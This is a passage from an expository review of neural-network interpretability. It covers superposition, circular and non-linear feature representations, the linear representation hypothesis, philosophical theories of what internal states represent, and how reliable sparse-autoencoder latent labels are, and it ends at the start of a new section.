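The two neighbours of feature 1 each read 0.309, the cosine of 72 degrees, although neither is present. This false signal is called interference. A neuron can remove it by subtracting 0.309 from each reading and replacing negative results with zero. Feature 1 then reads 0.691 and the others read 0. Multiplying by a constant restores feature 1's reading to 1.

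Now let features 1 and 3 be active together, so that $h = w_1 + w_3$. The readings are

$$0.191, \quad 0.618, \quad 0.191, \quad -0.5, \quad -0.5.$$

The two features that are present nearly cancel each other, and feature 2, which lies between them, collects interference from both. Only feature 2 remains after the threshold, so the network would output the absent feature and miss the two that are present. When neighbouring features such as 1 and 2 are present together, each reads 1.309, which passes the threshold and gives the right pair at too high a strength. The five non-neighbouring pairs, out of ten possible pairs, fail completely.

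Whether this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about one input in a thousand. The crowded arrangement then rarely makes mistakes, while a layer that kept two features at right angles and dropped the other three would miss those three every time they occurred. If each is active on 30% of inputs, two or more coincide on 47%, and the crowded arrangement is wrong too often to be useful. Sparsity, the rarity of each feature, is therefore central to the theory. In the toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained, networks stored more features than they had dimensions when the features were sparse.

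Recovering the features depends on the threshold as much as on sparsity. Shi and colleagues consider two features stored in a single dimension. If they point in opposite directions, the state is $h = x_1 - x_2$. Keeping only positive values of $h$ recovers $x_1$ whenever $x_2$ is zero, and keeping only negative values, with the sign flipped, recovers $x_2$ whenever $x_1$ is zero. As the features become rarer, the error of this method vanishes as a share of each feature's variance. A linear readout can't remove the other feature's contribution, so it leaves at least half of that variance unexplained however rare the features are.

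Real layers have far more than two dimensions. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 0.03 (one divided by the square root of 1,000). With 100 such features active, their interference on an absent feature mostly cancels, leaving about 0.3. If all 100 happened to push the same way, the interference would be about 3 and would swamp any real signal. A guarantee that covers every combination therefore requires a wider layer. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map that recovers every combination needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activation vector needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor.

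*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear representation and linear readout as separate assumptions, and shows that even a layer that meets both can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons. However, the next layer can't pick out all of those features individually, because each of its neurons takes only one linear reading. The result also doesn't show that any trained network comes near the storage limit.

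### Circles

In the arithmetic above, every feature is a single number along a single line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Any two one-dimensional features together also fill a plane, so the paper calls a multi-dimensional feature reducible if a rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and dog breeds in the second. Points on a circle split in neither way, because each coordinate constrains the other and both are in use at once.

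Researchers searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two openly available language models, by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions. In both models, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in order, and another did the same for the months. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility.

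A model may not use a circle found in its activations, just as Sharma and colleagues' bracket transformers may not use nesting depth. So Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give, so its circles are evidence of structure in its activations but not that it uses that structure in these tasks.

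In the two capable models, Engels and colleagues then moved the state for the starting day to the point on the circle that belongs to a different day, and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day. The circle is therefore enough to represent the day when the rest of the vector is set to its average. There could still be a second copy of the information elsewhere in the vector, since the averaging would have erased it. Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, and found that the model's answer depended on the angle.

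The circle satisfies some of the linear claims and fails others. If the seven days sit at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, their positions along Monday's direction are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for its neighbours, and −0.22 or −0.90 for the rest. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Monday from the other days, and a linear probe can read each day in the same way. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) uses this argument to defend the linear view, saying that the days together may form a curve but each day is a point that a linear probe can separate from the others.

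No fixed steering vector can move every day of the week one day later, because that move is a rotation. If the days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), going from Monday to Tuesday means adding (−0.38, 0.78). Adding that vector again leads to a point about 1.6 from the centre, at an angle between Tuesday and Wednesday, instead of to Wednesday.

Engels and colleagues say that their circles are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Olah's criteria also allow such features. On his account, scaling each point of a feature's curve gives a ray, and position along the ray is intensity. The days of the week roughly fit that description, since Engels and colleagues found an additional "intensity" direction that makes the shape more like a cone than a circle.

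Olah suggested that continuity would be a reason to treat such a structure as one feature, for instance if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" lies further towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" towards Sunday. This supports the multi-dimensional reading over seven separate day features arranged in a ring. But Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples, and could not tell whether their method had missed them or few existed.

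### Onions and curves

A more serious challenge comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single state vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and repeat them in order. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 numbers in their state. All of them learned the task, and the smallest repeated 95% of sequences exactly.

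To learn how the state keeps track of which token came where, Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position. They trained a rotation of the state to find the best candidates, then used interchange interventions to replace the token at one position without disturbing the rest. Next they looked for subspaces that hold pairs of adjacent tokens. Neither search succeeded for the smallest networks, so they tested the idea that a vector's direction gives the token and its size gives the position. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced exactly the intended sequence.

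| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear subspace per adjacent pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Position as magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The magnitude code is called an onion because the network has to peel it layer by layer. Suppose token $a$ is $(1, 0)$, token $b$ is $(0, 1)$, and positions one, two and three have the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence $a, b, a$ gives the state $(1.01, 0.1)$. The first component is the largest, so the first token is $a$. Subtracting $a$ at scale 1 leaves $(0.01, 0.1)$, where the second component is the largest, so the second token is $b$. Subtracting $b$ at scale 0.1 leaves $(0.01, 0)$, so the third token is $a$.

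A single linear reading cannot determine whether the second token is $b$. The position along $b$ is 0.1 or 0.11 when only the second token, or the second and third, are $b$. It is 1 or 1.01 when the first token is $b$ and the second is $a$, and 1.1 or 1.11 when the first two are both $b$. As the number rises, the correct answer goes from yes to no and back to yes, so no threshold can separate the cases. The reading claim therefore fails for this code, even if each feature is given more dimensions. The addition claim still holds loosely, because the state is a sum. A form of steering also works, since adding 0.1 times $(b - a)$ changes the second token from $a$ to $b$, provided that the researcher knows it was $a$. But scaling a vector changes a token's position in the sequence, not its intensity, which directly violates Olah's requirement.

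This makes the onion a much better candidate for a refutation than the circles. The evidence that the small networks use it is fairly good, though partly indirect. The magnitude intervention also works on the large networks, which have clean linear subspaces, so the case for an onion code also depends on the failure of the linear searches on the small networks. Csordás and colleagues checked that failure by running their search on equally small networks trained without feeding each output token back in as the next input, and it found linear subspaces in those. Probe results also support the onion code. Probes that tried to decode the whole sequence at once failed on the small networks, while probes that decoded and removed one token at a time succeeded.

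Giving each combination of position and symbol its own direction would cause a lot of interference in the small networks. Nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations, and the longest sequences activate nine of them at once in only 64 dimensions. With the onion code, the network has to tell apart only 30 directions. Large networks have more dimensions and mostly don't need the onion code. Csordás and colleagues suspect that language models may have the same problem as the small networks, because they track a vast number of features in a comparatively small state, but did not test transformers. They also accept that an onion code suits only tasks that recall items in order or in reverse, since a network cannot reach the third layer without removing the first two. Their result shows that training can produce a non-linear code, but it is little evidence of how common such codes are in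 language models.

Since then, work on language models has mostly found curved representations. Lee and colleagues list spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how Llama 3.2 represents the mean and standard deviation of an inferred probability distribution. When the representation is curved, the best probe direction changes with the mean, so a probe fitted at one end of the curve is inaccurate at the other. A probe that works along the whole curve needs a subspace of at least two dimensions.

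Like the circles, this alone refutes only the one-dimensional version. A curve that fits in a small subspace can still combine with other features by vector addition. The addition claim would be in doubt if the curves for two features failed to add, and *The Shape of Beliefs* raises the possibility that mean and standard deviation interact non-linearly. It also describes an alternative to directions, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis of 2025, in which each concept occupies a convex region and an activation vector is a sum of points from several regions. The same vector can be split into such points in more than one way.

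### Directions that do not affect the output

A direction that separates two groups of inputs differing in some characteristic may not be a feature the network uses. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) consider networks whose neurons output zero when their total input is negative. They argue that such a network can treat the two groups as distinct features only if their activations are linearly separable at some layer, but that separability is not enough. A later layer might have weights of zero, or add a constant so negative that its neurons output zero for both groups, which would make the groups' activations identical in that layer.

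The Linear Centroids Hypothesis is that features are linear directions among a network's centroids, which summarise its local responses, rather than among its activations. A piecewise-linear network divides its inputs into regions and applies one fixed set of weighted sums within each region. For a given input, each entry of the centroid is the sum of the outputs' sensitivities to the corresponding entry of the activation vector. In symbols, the centroid is $J^\top \mathbf{1}$, where $J$ is the matrix of sensitivities and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Suppose a layer holds colour and shape as $(c, s)$, with $s$ positive for eggs and negative for cubes, and the next stage outputs $s$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The centroid is then $(0, 1)$ for every egg and $(0, 0)$ for every cube. The activations separate red from blue, but the centroids do not, because the output doesn't depend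 on colour.

Walker and colleagues tested this on photographs of clothing that they coloured with ten colours. In some versions of the data the colour predicted the type of garment, and in others it was random. They trained networks to name the garment, then trained linear probes to read the colour from either the activations or the centroids. The probes on activations could read the colour even when it was random, while those on centroids could read it only to the extent that it helped name the garment. In Llama 3.1 8B, centroid probes trained to separate likely from unlikely continuations of a text also transferred better than activation probes to judging whether statements were true.

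The lemma is a good objection to the common method of finding a direction and calling it a feature. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, because the claim that features are directions does not imply that every direction is a feature. Sharma and colleagues' experiments with bracket transformers had already given a reason to distinguish the two claims.

Centroids depend on which set of weighted sums applies to an input, so they also do not reflect features that a later stage uses in the same way for every input. If that stage outputs the colour $c$, its sensitivity to colour is the same for red and blue objects. Every centroid is then identical, and a probe on the centroids would find nothing, although colour is the only thing that affects the output. The method is only approximate for transformers, because their local responses change smoothly and do not fall into exact regions.

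### Whether the hypothesis can be false

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The circular features refute the strong version if "direction" means a single line, and the onion representations refute it even if a feature may fill a larger subspace. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls a still stronger claim, that all features are universal and disentangled directions, "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but adds that directions approximate many features well over a useful range.

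By contrast, grammatical number is probably enough to confirm the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, and no failure to find linear representations of other features could count against it. Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak version should be called a hypothesis, but most papers that invoke the linear representation hypothesis rely on something like it.

The result of a test can depend on how the researcher describes the feature. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested whether linear probes could recover the board from the activations of a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Probes for "black" and "white" were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The second description makes sense because the model predicts moves for both players in turn. But a researcher who may always try another description after a failure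 can indefinitely protect the hypothesis that features are directions. Dropping the requirement of linearity does not solve this problem, because a researcher free to re-describe the activations with any function can make almost any account fit.

Lee and colleagues propose that every claim should name the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data. Such a claim can be shown to be false, but it covers very little, and a new model with different training data may behave differently. A claim about when linear directions form would be more useful, and Merullo and colleagues have proposed one. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, they found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. Failing to find a direction doesn't prove that there is none, but researchers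 can use frequency to make a prediction about a new model before looking for its features, and then test it.

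## What makes an internal state represent something

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model that separates plural subjects from singular ones. Calling it the plural direction implies that it represents plurality, but the same measurements would fit other interpretations. Most English plurals end in "s", and "are" tends to follow them, so the direction might instead represent the noun's ending or the verb that comes next. Neuroscientists and philosophers discussed this problem long before language models existed, often using the frog as an example.

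### The frog's eye

Frogs hunt by sight. According to *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959), a frog will starve surrounded by motionless food, yet it will leap at any moving object about the size of an insect or a worm. Earlier physiologists had tested the frog's eye with small spots of light and sorted the fibres of the optic nerve by whether they fired when the light came on, went off, or both. Lettvin and colleagues thought that spots could mislead, since real objects also have size, edges and curvature. They recorded from single fibres while moving discs, rectangles and other objects around in front of the frog's eye, to find out which "common features" each group of fibres responded to.

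They found four groups of fibres, all little affected by the general level of light. Some fibres responded to a sharp edge that came into view and stayed there, others to moving edges, and others to dimming. The rest, which they called net convexity detectors, responded to small dark objects with curved or pointed outlines. In a fibre covering a patch of the view about 7 degrees wide, a dark square 8 degrees wide produced no response if it entered the patch edge first, but a good response if it entered corner first. Waving a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye produced no response. A fly-sized object moving across the photograph produced an excellent response, but the same object produced none when it was fixed to the photograph and moved with it.

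Lettvin and colleagues admit that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", in the passage that gives the blog post *A system for detecting an accessible bug* its title. Heeger's *Perception Lecture Notes* describe many of the neurons they recorded as selective for "the kinds of things that frogs ought to care about". But it isn't obvious that a fibre's signal means "bug" rather than "food" or just "small dark moving thing".

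In a pond, the three descriptions apply on nearly the same occasions, but in the laboratory a black disc on a magnet is small, dark and moving without being a bug or food. If the signal means "small dark moving thing", it is accurate and a frog that snaps at the disc makes its mistake at some later stage, whereas if it means "bug" or "food", the signal is false. More recordings won't settle which meaning is right, because the fibre fires in the same way under all three interpretations. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, that the debate between "frog food" and "small moving objects" continues.

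Around the same time, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to a bar or an edge at one particular angle and hardly at all at others. Neuroscientists came to call cells like these "feature detectors", and researchers later applied the term to artificial neurons such as the curve detectors in vision networks. The same ambiguity about what a detector represents carried over with the term. Calling a cell an edge detector chooses one of several interpretations. Baker and colleagues point out that a cell that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture.

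### Four theories of content

The view that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire, faces two objections. First, it counts too many states as representations, since a person's heart rate would represent their excitement. Second, it leaves no room for misrepresentation. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's version, a state can carry the information that a bug is present only if a bug is present, so it could never falsely signal a bug. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that the view would explain why probes seem relevant to representation, since a probe measures this kind of information.

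A looser version, based on correlation, allows exceptions but runs into what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates it with a brain state that dogs normally cause and that a horse sometimes causes in poor light. The problem is to explain why the state represents dogs rather than dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light. Suppose that one of the frog's fibres fires 100 times in a day, 95 times at flies and 5 times at drifting seeds. "Fly" fits 95 of the firings, while "fly or drifting seed" fits all 100. If the best correlation determined content, the fibre would represent "fly or drifting seed", and the frog would make no mistake when it snapped at a seed.

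Teleosemantics, the most influential reply, ties content to function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped the animals that had hearts. Likewise, according to Ruth Millikan and Dretske, a state represents the thing that evolution favoured it for indicating or for helping the animal respond to. Firing at seeds did not help frogs, so a fibre that fires at a seed misrepresents it.

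This deals with the seeds, but it leaves the frog's signal ambiguous, because the same evolutionary history supports two interpretations. For Millikan, the signal represents what had to be true for the response to succeed, and snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the object was food. For Karen Neander, it represents what the visual system evolved to respond to, and a retina can respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value. A separate objection, and the best known, is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical copy of a human being produced by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. The copy would behave like anyone else, but it has no evolutionary history, so on the classical view none of its states would represent anything.

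Others put more weight on what later parts of the system do with a state. The frog catches prey partly because of this signal, and some studies report that it hunts cardboard cutouts with the general shape and movement of worms just as it hunts worms. This suggests that the frog relies only on what worms and cutouts have in common. However, affecting behaviour isn't enough to make a state represent something. Baker and colleagues note that a stroke could disrupt prey capture without representing anything. They contrast this with stimulating just the right neurons to make the frog hallucinate a worm, in which case it would snap because of what the state represents. Telling these cases apart takes a hypothesis about what the state represents, which the theory was supposed to provide.

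The last family of theories holds that an internal state represents something by resembling it. On this view, a map represents a city because the distances between its marks match the distances between places, and the circle of weekdays in Mistral 7B may represent the week because its points are in the order of the days. But if the seven points are evenly spaced, rotating the circle by a seventh of a turn moves Monday's point to where Tuesday's was without changing any of the distances. Counting mirror images, there are fourteen ways to match the days to the points that preserve the structure, and the structure fits any other cycle of seven equally well. Identifying Monday's point requires knowing which words produce it or what the model does with it.

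This objection bears on *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh and colleagues found that as models improve, they increasingly agree on which inputs are similar, and proposed that they are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that a structure shared by two systems does not determine what either one represents. They also cite work from 2026 in which many of the reported similarities disappeared once the researchers controlled for the greater number of accidental matches in larger models.

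Most current theories combine these ingredients. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say that people often want to credit a state with content when it has the right causal role, which includes both what produces the state and what it affects.

### Training in place of natural selection

Language models have no ancestors, so a theory that bases content on evolution alone would leave them with no representations. Landau and Keren turn to Nicholas Shea, whose 2018 theory allows learning and design to give states their functions too. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content when lightning first created him. They would acquire it as he acted, learned from the results and developed habits that worked.

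For a network, the obvious counterpart of natural selection is gradient descent. Suppose that early in training a model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a probability of 0.5. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, or 0.69. Many small changes to the weights then produce a direction that separates plural from singular subjects, and connections from this direction to the prediction of the verb. The probability of "are" rises to 0.9, and the loss falls to 0.11. The finished model has this direction because it lowered the loss on sentences like this one, much as the frog has its fibres because they helped earlier frogs to eat.

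Evolution selects among varying animals, while gradient descent adjusts a single network, but this difference probably doesn't matter. A function, in the relevant sense, requires that a thing exists because of what it did, and the plural direction meets that condition. By-products are a bigger worry. The noise a heart makes is a by-product, and a layer may likewise contain states that correlate with some property even though nothing in training favoured them for it. Finding a readable state in a trained network is therefore not enough to show that the state has a function.

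The frog's problem also arises for training. A language model is trained to predict what people write. This is harmless for grammatical number, which is a property of the text. But suppose a state is active for statements placing Paris in France. Its function could be to track where Paris is, or to track what writers say about where Paris is, and as long as writers are right, both would reduce the loss equally. The two differ for popular misconceptions, where the loss on ordinary text favours the misconception. So training can give states functions, as natural selection does, but it supports claims that a state represents something about language more firmly than claims that it represents something about the world.

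Functions can also change. Baker and colleagues describe a region of the human visual system that may have evolved to represent faces and objects and that now carries information about written words. A network trained for one task and retrained for another may reuse its states in the same way, so its first training doesn't permanently fix what they represent.

### Three criteria and one probe

Jacqueline Harding tried in 2023 to turn these theories into something that a researcher could test. She proposed three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property while a system performs some task:

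- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible for the pattern to get the property wrong.

Consider a probe for the number of the subject, applied to a language model's activation vector at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet".

The information criterion needs a probe and a baseline to compare it with. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much a state adds to what the probe could have learned from the baseline alone. The starting vector for "cabinet" is a good baseline here because it is the same whether the subject is "key" or "keys". If the probe does better with the later state, the model must have brought the information over from the subject. At "keys", the later state would add much less, since the word itself shows that the subject is plural.

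Testing the use criterion requires an intervention, but deleting the direction isn't enough. Williams and colleagues report Harding's objection to iterative nullspace projection, the probe-and-delete procedure that Hao and Linzen used on BERT. She argues that it can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from other content that tends to accompany it. Deleting a direction that represents whether a noun ends in "s" would also make the model worse at choosing the verb. The test therefore needs phrases in which number and the final "s" don't match, such as "The children near the door", whose subject is plural but has no final "s", and "The news from the village", whose subject is singular but has one. If the direction represents number, the model's state for the first phrase should lie at the plural end and its state for the second at the singular end, and moving either state to the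 opposite end should switch the verb between singular and plural.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher has to look at the model's mistakes. Pythia-1b got about 52 in every thousand of the sentence pairs described earlier wrong. Suppose that in one of these pairs the subject is singular, the state lies at the plural end and the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". This looks like misrepresentation, but the probe could be misclassifying the state, so the researcher should move the state to the singular end and check that the verb changes to "is".

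If the state was at the singular end all along and the model still preferred "are", the error came later. Baker and colleagues call this misuse, and compare the model to people wearing prism glasses, who reach to one side of an object even though their visual system still has good information about where it is.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) criticises two parts of the proposal. First, Harding ties representation to a task, which makes claims about representation less general. A direction that represents number when the model chooses a verb might need to be assessed separately when the model answers "How many keys are there?" That loss of generality seems acceptable, because it makes clear what the evidence covers. The paper also argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success or failure by themselves, so the possibility of misrepresentation doesn't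 belong in a list of criteria. Perhaps it doesn't belong in the definition, but the test should be kept, because only errors separate "fly" from "fly or drifting seed" in the frog example.

### The dispute over decoding

Neuroscientists train classifiers, called decoders, on recorded brain activity. In 2019 J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein argued against an assumption behind much of this work, which they named the decoder's dictum. It holds that if a decoder can recover some information from a pattern of activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. They object that a decoder may rely on differences in activity that no other part of the brain responds to.

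The view that decodable information is represented has some support when the decoder is linear. The output of the retina contains enough information to identify an object, but a linear decoder can't extract it. In the inferotemporal cortex, much further along the visual pathway, a linear decoder can read off properties of the object, so the brain has put the information into a form that one further stage of neurons could use. Baker and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that some stage does use it, but they say the assumption doesn't always hold, citing experimental evidence that some decodable information has no effect on behaviour.

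In neuroscience, the best evidence that a brain area represents something comes from interventions. When monkeys judge which way a field of dots is moving, many brain areas could carry information about the direction. Researchers credit area MT with representing it largely because intervening there changes what the monkeys decide. In humans, the fusiform face area responds to faces, but the stronger evidence is that stimulating it makes people see face-like images and damaging it impairs their ability to recognise faces. Such interventions usually affect large numbers of cells at once. In a neural network, a researcher can change one direction and nothing else, so there is less reason to rely on a decoder alone. Sharma and colleagues' bracket-matching transformers show the risk of doing so, because they did not need the depth directions that had been decoded with a probe.

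### The coffee latent

A similar problem arises for the labels on the latents of sparse autoencoders. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested such labels on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders for all 32 of its layers, with about 32,000 latents each. Around a million latents are far too many for people to label, so another language model, o4-mini, had written a short description of each, based only on samples of input text on which the latent was active.

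Some labels held up well. Latent 9463 in layer 18 is labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", and it was active on words about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Ronge and colleagues also wrote four sets of sentences, ranging from unrelated to coffee to directly about it, and the latent's activation rose from each set to the next. When they amplified the latent, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

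Latent 30028 in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was active on both "coffee shop" and "coffin". Ronge and colleagues prompted the model with "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", which it normally continues with text about a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the latent (a steering coefficient of −20), the model wrote about a "casket" instead.

They conclude that the latent refers to the string "coff" and not to the concept of coffee, which seems right. On that reading, the latent does fairly well on both information and use, since it is active on "coff" and suppressing it suppresses "coff". The label was wrong, most likely because ordinary text mentions coffee much more often than coffins, so a summary of typical examples would miss the difference. The case resembles that of the frog's fibre, with "coffee" corresponding to "fly", "words with coff in them"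 to "small dark moving thing", and the coffin to the disc on the magnet.

Other labels were also inaccurate. A latent labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison". Another, labeled "climate change and its impacts", was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Layer 18 has five latents with coffee in their labels. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label, and the latent with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five lists.

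Steering was unreliable too. Slightly amplifying the only tennis latent in layer 16 changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and getting tennis took a larger amplification.

Ronge and colleagues say that their cases are examples, not a representative sample, so the study doesn't measure how often labels are wrong. They argue that a few easily found failures are reason enough for concern if people mean to use latents to keep models safe. The study shows that a plausible label, written from the inputs that activate a latent, is a hypothesis about its content. A good way to test it is to find inputs, like "coffin", for which the label and its rivals make different predictions.

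### Use or usability

It is still an open question whether a state that the network never uses can represent anything. Baker and colleagues sort views of representation into three levels. At the first, a state represents something if it carries information about it. At the second, that information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a form the system could use. At the third, the system must use the state. They don't rank the levels, and say that each suits a different kind of research.

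The argument for the middle level is that a state can represent something before it has any effect. Someone may memorise the sound of a foreign phrase without knowing what it means. The memory does almost nothing until they learn the language, and then it enables them to understand and reply. If representation required use, it would be hard to describe what the earlier memory contributed to the learning. Similarly, engineers who adapt a network trained for one task to another need the information to be in the network in a convenient form, whether or not the original network used it.

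Whether information is usable depends on what is using it. The message in an encrypted file is usable only to someone with the key. Any information in a layer is usable by some sufficiently powerful decoder, so a claim of usability is meaningful only if it specifies the decoder, such as a linear probe or the network's next layer.

The purpose of the claim should probably determine whether a model has to use a state for that state to represent something. To explain why a model wrote "are", we need a state that the model used, because an unused state had no part in producing the word. But a monitor that reads the model's activations needs only a state it can read, at least until further training changes that state.

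Problems arise when researchers use evidence of usability to support a claim about use. In a small, informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which notion of representation they had in mind when they thought and which they worked with in their publications. Some thought in terms of use but published in terms of usability, and nobody reported the reverse.

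The same gap exists for sparse autoencoders. Ronge and colleagues point to a footnote in Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet that compared ways of predicting how much switching off a latent would change the output. An estimate based on the latent's connection to the output did much better than the strength of its activation. Yet people usually look at activation strength when they decide what a latent represents.

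### Whole propositions

All the contents discussed so far are properties or things, such as plural, coffee, Monday or fly. According to Williams and colleagues, David Chalmers pointed out in 2025 that a network's states could also represent entire propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and that general talk of features obscures this possibility.

A list of active features isn't a proposition. Suppose a model has directions for dog, man and biting, and represents a sentence by adding them. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" would then have the same vector. To distinguish the two sentences, a model must have something more, perhaps separate directions for the biter and the bitten. It is an open question whether and how models build representations of facts from representations of things and properties.

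The closest work looks for a state that registers whether a statement is true. In 2023 two groups trained probes that could distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and one group described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". Williams and colleagues recount the reply by Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who found that the probes generalised badly to new kinds of statement. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if the model uses it in a way that fits its content, which is Harding's use criterion. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better sets of statements and used interventions to check that the states they found affected the model's output appropriately.

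Even a probe that passed all these tests would leave out the attitude taken toward the proposition. Believing that the house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire, but the proposition is the same, so a probe that detects only the proposition would give the same reading for both.

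## Whether a network has one correct set of features

Ronge and colleagues could ask whether a latent represents coffee or the string "coff" only because an autoencoder had already divided Llama's activations into latents. Another autoencoder might divide them differently. Many researchers hoped that large enough autoencoders would all arrive at the same complete list of what a network represents. In principle, someone could then check a claim such as "this model will never lie" by going through the list. Experiments since 2023 have mostly gone against this hope, but researchers disagree about whether the autoencoders are inadequate or the idea of a single list is wrong.

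### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list $f$ of latent activations, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, and researchers usually fix its length at 1. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise

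$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its autoencoder has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder computes the vector's position along each direction and subtracts 0.2. For $x = (1.5, 0.1)$ the positions are 1.5, 0.1 and −0.98, and the subtraction leaves 1.3, −0.1 and −1.18. ReLU keeps only the first, so the decoder returns $1.3 \times (1, 0) = (1.3, 0)$. The squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.05$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is $0.1 \times 1.3 = 0.13$, and the loss is 0.18. Many newer autoencoders, known as TopK, have no penalty and keep the $k$ largest activations for each vector.

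Real autoencoders are much larger. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 latents on activation vectors from GPT-2 Small, which have 768 entries. Roughly 35 to 44 latents were active on a typical token. The largest autoencoder in Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents. Anthropic's researchers thought a complete set might be orders of magnitude larger, though Ronge and colleagues point out that they did not say precisely what a complete set would be.

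Sparse autoencoders are based on a model of the visual cortex that Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1996. The model described patches of natural photographs as sums of a few elements from a learned list, with a penalty for using many elements at once. The learned elements looked like short edges at particular angles, much like the stimuli that activate the cells Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats. This agreement with recordings from real brains was an independent check on the method. Autoencoders for language models have no equally good check. Olshausen and Field also searched for the best combination of elements for each image, whereas the encoder of a sparse autoencoder has to find it in a single step.

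### Merged and absorbed latents

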